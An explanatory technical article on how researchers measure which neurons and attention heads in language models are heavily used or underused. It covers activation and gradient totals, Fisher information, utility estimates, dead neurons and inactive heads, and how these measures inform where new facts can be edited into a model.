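# Heavily used and underused units in language models, and how they guide the editing of facts

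## What does it mean to say that part of a language model is heavily used or underused?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model uses some of its parts more than others. Here, a "unit" means any part whose use researchers measure separately, from a single neuron to a whole attention component. Researchers measure how strongly each unit responds to text, or how strongly training has pushed to change it, and some use these measurements to decide where to add a new fact with the least damage to old ones.

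### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the stack in terms of a residual stream. Every token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the vectors and adds to them twice. First an attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

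A trained model should continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". The last word, "of", contains nothing about Paris, so attention has to bring that information from earlier in the sentence. An attention block consists of several heads, each with three matrices called the attention projections. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, which works like a search pattern. The key matrix turns each available token's vector into a key to compare with the query, and the value matrix extracts the content to pass on. The head scores how well each key matches the query, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. An output matrix then converts the average back into the form used by the residual stream.

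The feed-forward block consists of neurons. For an input vector *x*, neuron *i* computes an activation *aᵢ* = *f*(*wᵢ* · *x*), where *wᵢ* holds its incoming weights and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of *f*, ReLU, returns zero for any negative input, so the neuron is inactive when *wᵢ* · *x* is negative. Each neuron adds *aᵢvᵢ* to the stream, where *vᵢ* holds its outgoing weights, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons. In some models, each neuron has a second set of incoming weights, and its activation is the product of two values, one computed from each set. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula for the models it examines.

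Studies differ in what they call a "neuron". Ferrando and colleagues use the word in its usual sense, only for the feed-forward activations just described. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also treats each row or column of the attention projections as a neuron. *In Praise of Stubbornness*, by Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), counts coordinates of both the attention projections and the feed-forward block. So "the least used 10,000 neurons" can refer to quite different parts of a model in different studies.

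### The feed-forward block as a store of facts

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the formula above as a memory lookup. A neuron's incoming weights are a key that detects some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are a value that raises the probability of particular next tokens. In their illustration, one key responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and the matching value favours the word "while". On this reading, some neuron might respond to the vector for "Eiffel Tower" and push the stream towards "Paris".

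A model need not store each fact in a single neuron, though. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) define keys and values for the whole block instead. The key is the full list of neuron activations that an input produces, and the value is the block's output for that input. If *W* is the matrix of all the outgoing weights, then value = *W* × key. This usage is more convenient for editing, which aims to change the output for a given pattern of activations. In either usage, the keys and values are unrelated to those of attention, and *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) also warns about the shared names. Meng and colleagues write a factual association as a subject, a relation and an object, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). They hypothesise that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers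 recall the subject's properties when the model reaches the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

One matrix can hold many facts, as *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows with a simple construction. It gives each subject a vector *e* and each answer a vector *u*, forms the product *u eᵀ* for each fact (a matrix that returns *u* when it receives *e*), and adds all these matrices together. If the subject vectors are nearly perpendicular, feeding in the vector for the Eiffel Tower returns the vector for Paris plus a small remainder from every other fact. All the facts share the same matrix entries, and no entry is simply empty. The paper also proves that a one-layer transformer can keep its facts either in the attention value matrices or in the feed-forward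 block, which is a reason to count attention units as well as neurons.

### What a training step does

Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, the model reads some text and predicts the next token. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change for a small increase in each weight. Finally, the optimiser changes the weights. In the simplest version, it subtracts from each weight that weight's gradient times a small constant called the learning rate.

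Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and one of its outgoing weights feeds directly into the score for "Paris" (real models have more layers in between). Suppose also that the model gives "Paris" a probability *p* of 0.2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is *p* − 1 = −0.8, so the gradient with respect to the outgoing weight is 2 × −0.8 = −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the weight by 0.16, which raises the score for "Paris" by 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

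This arithmetic matters for measures of use in two ways. A neuron with activation zero gets no gradient on its outgoing weights, however wrong the prediction was. And once the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the same weight shrinks to −0.02, so further training on a fact the model has already learned barely changes the weights.

### Editing, its tests, and forgetting

Model editing means changing a trained model's weights to change its output about a chosen fact while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. For example, an edit might make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers often use such false facts because the model cannot have learned them in training, so any success must come from the edit.

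*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out the usual tests. Reliability measures whether the model now gives the new answer to the prompt the editor used. Generalisation measures whether it also gives that answer to a rephrasing, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". Locality measures whether unrelated answers have stayed the same, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researcher checks. Meng and colleagues argue that facts picked at random are a weak test, because damage is most likely to fall on neighbouring subjects. They therefore check other subjects that share the old answer, such as whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

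Damage on a larger scale has long been called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge when it trains on new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data, so a locality test is a small spot check for it. A model has to be changeable enough to learn and stable enough to keep what it learned before, a broader tension called the stability–plasticity dilemma.

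### Three senses of "used"

A study that calls a neuron heavily used may mean that the neuron is active on ordinary text. Researchers measure this by running the model over a background corpus, a sample of general text that stands in for everything the model should keep, and recording the activations. This takes little compute, but a neuron can activate strongly and still have little effect. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) raises this objection and multiplies each activation by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights.

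A neuron may also be called heavily used because the model's output depends on it. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a neuron's effect as the change in an output's probability when the neuron's activation is set to zero. It estimates that change from the activation and gradient to avoid switching off millions of neurons one at a time.

In the remaining sense, a neuron is heavily used if past training acted on it a lot. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) estimates how much each weight's changes during training reduced the loss. Clemente and colleagues add up the magnitude of each neuron's gradients over earlier training. They call the neurons with the lowest totals plastic, or "rarely used", and those with the highest totals stubborn, or "previously used".

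Papers often conflate these senses. For example, *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a neuron as "activated" if removing it changes the model's output by more than a threshold, which measures dependence rather than activity. The measures may well agree for many neurons in a trained model, but they don't have to, as a toy case can show.

In a hypothetical background corpus of 1,000 tokens, the Eiffel Tower prompt occurs once. Neuron A has activation 10 on every token, and its outgoing weight towards "Paris" is 0.01. Neuron B has activation 2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 everywhere else, and its outgoing weight towards "Paris" is 3. Total activation is 10,000 for A and 2 for B, so by activity A is five thousand times as heavily used. But switching off A at the prompt lowers the score for "Paris" by only 0.1, while switching off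 B lowers it by 6, so B matters sixty times as much for this fact. If the contributions to that score are instead added up over all 1,000 tokens, A's total is again larger, at 100 to B's 6. Dependence on a neuron is therefore specific to a particular output, and an average over general text can hide a neuron that one rare fact depends on entirely.

The effect of switching off a neuron depends on what replaces its activation. Knittel and Pfister use the activation's average instead of zero. Neuron A's activation always equals its average, so the replacement changes nothing, and by their test nothing depends on the neuron.

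Training history can conflict with both of the other measures. If researchers start counting gradients only after the model has learned where the Eiffel Tower is, neuron B's weights accumulate almost no gradient, because the prediction error is close to zero on the one prompt where B is active and B is inactive on all others. B then looks untouched, even though recall of the fact still depends on it. Conversely, early training may push a weight up and later training push it back down, which leaves a large total but no net change. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that running averages of squared gradients, a common stand-in for importance, have a related problem because they include gradients from earlier stages of training, when the weights had other values.

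### Where is the fact, and where is there room?

An editor can use a usage measure to find where the model holds a given fact, in order to change it there, or to find room for a new fact. Finding an existing fact requires measuring how much the model depends on each unit for one prompt, and in the toy case the answer is neuron B. To add a new fact, the editor looks for units the model doesn't need for anything else. Marek and colleagues use "spare capacity" to mean room in the model as a whole to absorb more information. An editor needs something more specific, because even a model with plenty of spare capacity has to store the new fact in particular weights.

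The same neuron can be the answer to both questions. Someone who looks for room for a new fact by counting activations will find B near the bottom of the list and may overwrite the location of the Eiffel Tower with a fact about a bridge in Lyon.

Several methods nonetheless assume that adding new knowledge to little-used parts of a model will disturb little of what is already there. Clemente and colleagues test whether underused neurons can take in new knowledge without interfering with the old. During training on new facts, they set the gradients of all other neurons to zero before the optimiser step, so that only the chosen ones change. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025) present *LoKI*, a method for finetuning (further training of an existing model on new material). They hypothesise that low-impact weights in the feed-forward blocks can serve as "safe zones" for new knowledge. They define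 use differently from Clemente and colleagues. Their low-impact weights are those that contribute little to the model's outputs, and their units are coordinates of the block's output, each with its own weights from all the neurons.

There is a sound argument for editing underused units in at least one of the three senses, low activity. If an editor adds a vector Δ to a neuron's outgoing weights, the block's output on any other text shifts by Δ times the neuron's activation on that text, so the output doesn't change where the neuron is silent. Low dependence doesn't give this protection. Neuron A contributes almost nothing to "Paris", so an editor who goes by dependence on that answer would consider it available for editing, but anything added to its outgoing weights reaches the residual stream at ten times its size on every token. A short training history doesn't protect other text by itself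 either, because it doesn't determine how active the neuron is now.

Editing a silent neuron is also guaranteed to leave the model's output unchanged only on texts where somebody has checked that the neuron is silent, and only if the edit is limited to its outgoing weights. A neuron that is silent on nearly all text is probably silent on the new fact's prompt too, and then changing its outgoing weights can't produce the new answer. The editor has to change the incoming weights so that the neuron responds to the new subject, but it may then also respond to other text where it used to be silent.

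## How is the use of a neuron or attention component measured?

Researchers measure a unit's use in several ways. Clemente and colleagues add up each unit's activations and its gradients while the model trains. Others count how often a unit is active, square its gradients, or estimate how much removing the unit would harm the model. These measures can rank the same neuron very differently.

### Running totals of activations and gradients

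Clemente and colleagues mostly study GPT-2 models, which have four large weight matrices in every layer. One produces the queries, keys and values for all the attention heads, and another is the attention output matrix. The other two hold the incoming and outgoing weights of the feed-forward neurons. The study treats every coordinate of each matrix's output as a neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and residual-stream vectors of 768 numbers, which gives 82,944 units, of which only 36,864 are feed-forward neurons in the usual sense.

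At each training step, the model reads a batch of sentences. The forward pass gives a unit an activation *a* at every token of every sentence. The backward pass gives it a gradient *g* there, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that activation rose. This is a gradient with respect to the unit's output. The gradients on the weights that feed the unit are proportional to it, so where *g* is zero, those weights get no gradient either. The two totals are then:

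- historical activation = the sum of |*a*| over all sentences, tokens and training steps
- historical gradient = the sum of |*g*| over all sentences, tokens and training steps

Clemente and colleagues also try two variations. One counts only the last token of each sentence, which they take to represent the fact in their short statements. The other standardises the numbers in each layer at each step, subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because layers differ in scale.

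Small choices like these can change the ranking. The paper's main text defines the totals as cumulative magnitudes, but the sums in its appendix have no absolute value signs. Without them, a neuron with gradients of +3 and −3 would total zero, the same as a neuron that training never changed. A neuron with −3 at every step would rank below both, as the most underused. Taking absolute values after the standardisation causes a different error. If three neurons in a layer have activations 2, 0 and 0.1, their standardised values are 1.41, −0.76 and −0.65, so in absolute terms the inactive neuron looks more active than the third.

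Activation is harder to interpret for attention units. A query coordinate affects the model only through its product with the matching key coordinate. If that key coordinate has the same value at every token, the product shifts all the attention scores equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The query coordinate could then have a large activation total without affecting the output. Its gradient would be zero, so the gradient total is the better guide in this case.

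### Three neurons over four steps

Suppose a model trains for four steps, with one token per step, and three feed-forward neurons have the following magnitudes.

| Neuron | Activation at each step | Historical activation | Gradient at each step | Historical gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

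Activation ranks the neurons A, B, C from most to least used, while gradient ranks them C, B, A. An editor looking for an underused neuron would therefore choose C based on activation but A based on gradient.

The better choice depends on which weights the editor plans to change. Adding a vector Δ to the outgoing weights shifts the block's output at every step by 2Δ for A and 0.1Δ for C, so C is safer. If the editor instead changes the incoming weights, and the neuron's activation rises by 0.5 on all four tokens as a side effect, the loss for C changes by about 0.5 at every step. For A, the loss doesn't change at the first three steps and changes by 0.05 at the fourth, so A is safer. This second comparison holds only if the change in activation is small, because it relies on gradients.

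The gradient total suits Clemente and colleagues' definition of a unit as one output coordinate of one matrix. For a feed-forward neuron, the weights that produce this coordinate are its incoming weights. Its outgoing weights contribute to the output coordinates of the next matrix, each of which has its own gradient total. A feed-forward neuron's gradient total therefore doesn't indicate what happens if someone changes its outgoing weights.

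### Counting how often a neuron is active

Neither total separates steady use from a single burst. Neuron B gets its whole activation total from one step, and a neuron with activation 1.25 at all four steps would have the same total. A frequency count tells them apart:

frequency = (number of tokens on which |*a*| > ε) ÷ (number of all tokens)

Here ε is a small threshold. Neuron A is active on every token and neuron B on one in four. For neuron C, the result depends on ε. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), which reports the share of "dormant" neurons in networks that learn by trial and error, gives 10⁻⁵ as an example threshold. C is active on every token at that threshold and on none at a threshold of 1. In a model with separate memory slots, a similar measure is the number of times the model reads each slot.

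With ReLU, the threshold can simply be zero. Many recent language models use gated functions instead, which multiply two values to get a neuron's activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the formula for a common one, SwiGLU:

activation = Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*), where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

Swish is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, so a negative gate value doesn't switch the neuron off. If the gate value is −1 and the other value is −10, the activation is −0.27 × −10, or about 2.7. The activation is exactly zero only if one of the two values is, which almost never happens, so anyone who calls one of these neurons inactive has to choose a threshold.

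GLUScope counts how often each of the four sign combinations of a neuron's gate and its other value occurs. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of general text. They examined a final-layer neuron whose outgoing weights favour the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens its gate was positive and its other value negative, and the strongest examples in that group mostly came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both values were negative on only 17.3% of tokens, but the strongest examples in that group came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". A frequency count that treated every negative gate as "off" would leave out the cases that show this neuron's purpose most clearly.

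*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a different criterion for each family of activation functions. A ReLU unit counts as inactive if its output is near zero, while a unit with Swish or a similar function counts as inactive if its output is low relative to the statistics of the batch. A relative threshold accounts for differences in scale, but it makes whether a neuron counts as inactive depend on which other texts are in the batch.

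### Squared gradients as a penalty

Elastic weight consolidation uses gradients to decide how freely each single weight may move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, train a network on task A and then on task B, and add a penalty to the loss for task B:

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ *Fᵢ* (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

In this formula, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ* is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. The spring's stiffness is *Fᵢ*, the weight's Fisher information, which is an average of its squared gradients on data from task A. A trained network sits near a minimum of its loss, where the gradients from different examples cancel and their plain average is close to zero. Squaring the gradients before averaging prevents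 this. Near a minimum, the Fisher information also equals the second derivative of the loss, so it measures how steeply the loss would climb if the weight moved away.

For comparison, Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalised changes to every weight equally while training a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. The equal penalty reduced forgetting of the first task, but it restricted the weights so much that the network couldn't learn the second one properly. When they set the penalty for each weight by its Fisher information instead, the network learned the second task well and kept the first.

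Squaring gradients gives large ones more influence than summing their magnitudes does. If the gradients in the table belonged to three single weights, their mean squares would be 0.0025 for A, 2.25 for B and 1 for C. B would rank above C, although C has the larger historical gradient.

The term "Fisher information" also covers several calculations, which *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares. By definition, the squared gradient is averaged over all the answers the model might give, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. Many implementations use only the correct answer, a shortcut known as the empirical Fisher. The difference is large for facts that a model has learned well. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.99, and consider the gradient with respect to the score for "Paris". The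 shortcut gives a squared gradient of 0.01², or 0.0001. The full definition also includes the 1% chance of some other answer, for which the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99, so the average is 0.0099. This is 99 times as large, so the full calculation reveals a dependence that the shortcut nearly misses.

Popular software libraries take a further shortcut by adding up a batch's gradients before squaring them. Gradients with opposite signs then cancel, while those with the same sign count for more. If the four steps in the table formed one batch and each neuron's gradients all had the same sign, C would score 4² = 16 and B would score 3² = 9, putting C ahead again.

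Van de Ven tested these choices by training a network on five image-classification tasks in sequence. Accuracy was 69.5% without the penalty, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 84.9% with the full definition. The full definition still gave 84.6% when applied to only 500 examples per task, so van de Ven recommends saving computation by using fewer examples. The full definition needs a separate gradient for each possible answer. Each task in this experiment had only two, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Drawing one answer at random from the model's predictions takes less computation and gives the right result on average. This method reached 83.8% in the same test, too small an improvement on the empirical Fisher to be conclusive.

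Low Fisher information doesn't guarantee that a weight can be changed without harm, either. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play the Atari game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that fell mostly on weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

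### Estimating the loss without a unit

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, measure dependence on a unit by the increase in loss when the unit is set to zero, and call this its utility. (Researchers score the importance of whole attention heads in a similar way.) To avoid an extra forward pass for every unit, they estimate it from quantities available at the current activation:

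utility ≈ −*g* × *a* + ½ × *c* × *a*²

Here *c* is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the activation. It is also approximated, using computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. A simpler version of the formula leaves out the second term. For a single weight, the same formula applies with the weight in place of the activation.

The products of gradient and activation add up to 0.2 for neuron A, 15 for B and 0.4 for C. B scores highest by this measure because it is the only one with a large activation and a large gradient at the same step. The table gives only magnitudes, but utility also depends on sign. If B's gradient was −3, its utility is +15, and by this estimate the model would do worse on that token without the neuron. If the gradient was +3, the utility is −15 and the model would do better without it. Historical gradient gives B the same total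 in both cases.

The method built on this score, called UPGD, changes each weight *w* by the rule

*w* ← *w* − α × (gradient + noise) × (1 − *Ū*)

where α is the learning rate and *Ū* is the weight's utility, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Weights with high utility move less, which protects what they contribute. Weights with low utility get most of the random noise as well as most of the gradient, because a useless weight may otherwise become hard to train at all. In principle, a weight with *Ū* = 1 doesn't move. In practice, Elsayed and Mahmood rescale by dividing each utility by the largest one and applying a sigmoid, a function that turns 1 into 0.73 and 0 into 0.5. The most useful weight in the network therefore still gets 27% of its update, and a weight with no utility gets 50%.

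UPGD is much less strict than the approach of Clemente and colleagues, who choose a list of neurons in advance and freeze all the others. It also recalculates its scores throughout training, so a weight can gain protection as the network comes to rely on it. UPGD matched or beat the alternatives on all the long sequences of image-recognition tasks used to train small networks in the experiments. These results show that utility can guide learning in small networks, but the experiments didn't test whether it can identify where a language model has room for a fact.

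### Small gradients and learned facts

A small gradient can mean that a neuron is idle or, as in the Eiffel Tower example, that it carries a fact the model has already learned. After Clemente and colleagues finetuned a model on a set of facts, those facts produced gradients near zero, while new or conflicting facts produced larger ones.

Utility estimates have the same problem. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, and a single neuron contributes 6 to the score for "Paris". Without that neuron, the probability would fall to about 0.20 and the loss would rise by 1.61. The simpler utility formula, which multiplies the contribution by the current gradient, estimates this rise at 0.06. Adding the second-derivative term increases the estimate to 0.24, still less than a sixth of the true rise. An editor who ranked neurons by estimated utility could easily mistake this one for an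 underused neuron.

Papers on reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, disagree about the same point. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) finds inactive neurons by gradient magnitude instead of activation, arguing that gradients show directly whether a neuron is still learning. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that a neuron may have a zero gradient despite a substantial activation. It therefore uses the gradient of the network's outputs instead of the gradient of the loss, and counts a neuron as silent only if both this gradient and the activation vanish. Both papers look for neurons that have stopped learning in order to reset them, and a low loss gradient may be a reasonable sign for that purpose. Someone who edits a model and wants to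 keep its old facts has more reason to follow the second paper, because a neuron can stop learning when it has already learned something.

For language models, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measure the effect on the output by experiment. They take a prompt that the model answers correctly, such as a question about the capital of Japan, and raise or lower one feed-forward neuron's activation in small steps. At each step they record the change in the probability of the correct answer, and they fit a straight line through the results:

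change in probability ≈ *G* × change in activation

The slope *G* is the neuron empirical gradient. A straight line fits most neurons well. With shifts of up to 2 in either direction, at least 92% of the sampled neurons passed a linearity test in six of the seven models examined, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B.

Running the model 100 times for each prompt and every neuron would be far too slow, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the slope from a single backward pass. They multiply the gradient of the probability by the sign of the neuron's activation. They adopted this sign correction because it fits the measurements, but it is puzzling, since their explanation of the linearity implies that the slope should equal the gradient for small shifts. Estimated and measured slopes correlated at 0.59 to 1.00 across the models. The estimate took 0.16 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared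 with 19 seconds for an older method.

When Zhao and colleagues added up the magnitudes of the slopes, the total kept growing until they had included every neuron, so most neurons had at least some influence on the answer. About half of the slopes were positive and half were negative. The effects of different neurons were also partly additive. With 4,096 neurons shifted at once, predictions from the individual slopes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual change.

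This measure can also understate a neuron's importance for well-learned facts. When the probability of "Paris" is near 0.99, even a large rise in its score hardly changes the probability, so the slope is small even if the fact depends on the neuron. The slope of the score itself wouldn't shrink in this way. Each slope describes one neuron's effect on one answer to one prompt, so an editor who wants to measure a neuron's general use has to repeat the measurement over a large body of text.

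### Working without the pretraining record

Outside researchers can't total a typical released model's gradients from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, because they receive the final weights but not those gradients. In their main experiments, Clemente and colleagues therefore total the gradients from a later stage, in which they train the model on 2,000 facts. A "plastic" neuron in these experiments is one that received little gradient during that later stage. It may have received a lot during pretraining, and some of what the model learned then may still depend on it.

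Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a partial record of training in the form of a running average of each weight's squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* proposes reusing these averages to estimate Fisher information without extra computation. A developer could release them along with the weights. With Adam's default setting, however, they mostly reflect the last thousand or so steps, a small part of a long pretraining run. The gradients are also averaged over each batch before they are squared, so the estimate has the same weakness as the batch shortcut that van de Ven describes.

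A gradient total also may not reflect how much training changed a unit's weights, because Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of that weight's running average of squared gradients. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large, consistent gradients. Even a total covering all of pretraining could be low for a unit whose weights changed a lot.

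The other option is to measure use on a sample of text after training, as Gerstner and Schütze do with OLMo. A researcher can also run the backward pass on the sample and compute Fisher information or utility for the current weights. For editing, a sample may be better than a history, since the damage from an edit depends on how the current model works. But a sample can miss rare facts. If a fact comes up once in every 100 million tokens, a sample of 20 million has about an 18% chance of including it, and a neuron that is active only for that fact will probably look unused.

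## How unevenly are neurons and attention heads used, and are the rarely used ones spare?

In some layers of OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the feed-forward neurons stayed at zero on a sample of over 20 million tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) call such neurons "dead" in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. A count on a sample can't establish that these neurons do nothing, but if that is true, they are an obvious place to put new facts. Many newer models have almost no neurons that are dead in this sense.

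### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues examined OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is active when its output is above zero. The sample combined Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, mathematics exercises, legal texts, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. They called a neuron dead if it was never active on this sample.

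All the dead neurons were in the first half of the models. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. But the 350M model had no dead neurons. It normalises its vectors after each attention and feed-forward block, whereas the other OPT models do so before each block. This small design choice may determine whether a model has dead neurons.

Many of the live neurons in the early layers respond to single words. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires at least 95% of the time when those tokens occur. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, each usually covering variants of one word. Over 80% of token detectors lower the score of the token they detect, which helps the model move on from the current word to the next. Other neurons respond to position regardless of content.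 In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire in certain ranges of positions and together cover the whole length of the text.

Voita and colleagues suggest that a large model can give many words and short phrases their own neurons in the early layers because there are relatively few of them. Later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. If they are right, only layers that do simple work have unused neurons, and someone who wants to edit facts in the second half of the model won't find any.

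### Newer models and concentrated influence

Many newer models use smooth activation functions, often gated ones, whose output is almost never exactly zero. In *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) recorded neuron outputs in Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 and found almost none at zero. They attribute this partly to the newer models' more efficient use of parameters. But the activation functions alone would produce the same result, so the lack of zeros doesn't show that these models have less spare capacity.

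Use is still very uneven in these models when measured by influence on the output. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. A layer has 14,336 neurons, so if all were equally influential, each would be in the top five on about 0.035% of prompts. Seventeen neurons were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, over 570 times as often.

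Other neurons form small groups with narrow functions. In one group, six neurons in six different layers promote words that start with a vowel after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", where the model gave its top prediction an average probability of 0.57. Setting the six neurons to zero changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they instead removed all 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers except the six and four of the "always on" neurons, the probability changed by only 0.08 on average.

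Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage because the others compensated. An editor who removed neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that all six were spare. But most predictions can't be explained by so few neurons. The groups Shilov and colleagues found, with up to 128 neurons each, could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts.

### Attention heads

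Attention heads show the same redundancy. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, had a statistically significant effect on translation quality when removed, and for 4 of those, quality improved.

To remove many heads at once, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measured how sensitive the loss is to the mask:

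*I_h* = average of |∂loss/∂ξ_h| = average of |Att_h · ∂loss/∂Att_h|

Here Att_h is the output vector of head *h*, and the average is over a sample of text. The second form follows from the chain rule. It uses the absolute value of the product of activation and gradient from Elsayed and Mahmood's simpler utility estimate, so opposite effects on different sentences don't cancel.

Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of score, starting with the lowest. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model with no noticeable harm, and about 40% from BERT, an older language model that they had finetuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points performance fell sharply, so most of the heads had to be kept, even though almost any single head could be removed on its own.

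The unevenness develops during training. In a smaller translation model, the heads were about equally important in the first two passes through the training data. From the tenth pass on, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of inactive heads in current language models. Earlier researchers had looked for heads that attend mostly to the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and many heads then put most of the weight on the first token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. But a head can also output almost nothing by attending to several tokens with small value vectors, and looking only for first-token attention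 misses such heads.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores for how inactive a head is, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They set the heads that each score identified as inactive to zero while the model answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. This share averaged 4.61% with the first-token score and 12.18% with the best of the other scores, where it ranged from 5.76% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.60% in a finetuned version of OLMo-2-7B. The most reliable score was the size of the head's output relative to the average for its layer. The 12.18% is probably a slight overestimate, because it uses whichever score did best for each model on the same test.

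These inactive heads aren't necessarily free for an editor to use. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose them separately for each input, so the heads in the inactive 12% may differ from one question to the next. They also cite a study of Llama-2-7B by Guo and colleagues, who found that the effect of removing a head can depend on whether the text comes from Wikipedia or GitHub. The heads that Michel and colleagues removed stayed off for every input, which is closer to what an editor needs, but each of their models did only one task.

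### Removing small activations or small contributions

If rarely used units are spare, removing them should do little harm, and the best measure of use should be the one that predicts which removals are harmless. Researchers have run this kind of test to speed up language models, which compute faster if they can skip some neurons. Song and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest outputs and tested the models on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical knowledge. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% in accuracy with over 60% of its neurons removed, but Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot of accuracy with less than 20% removed.

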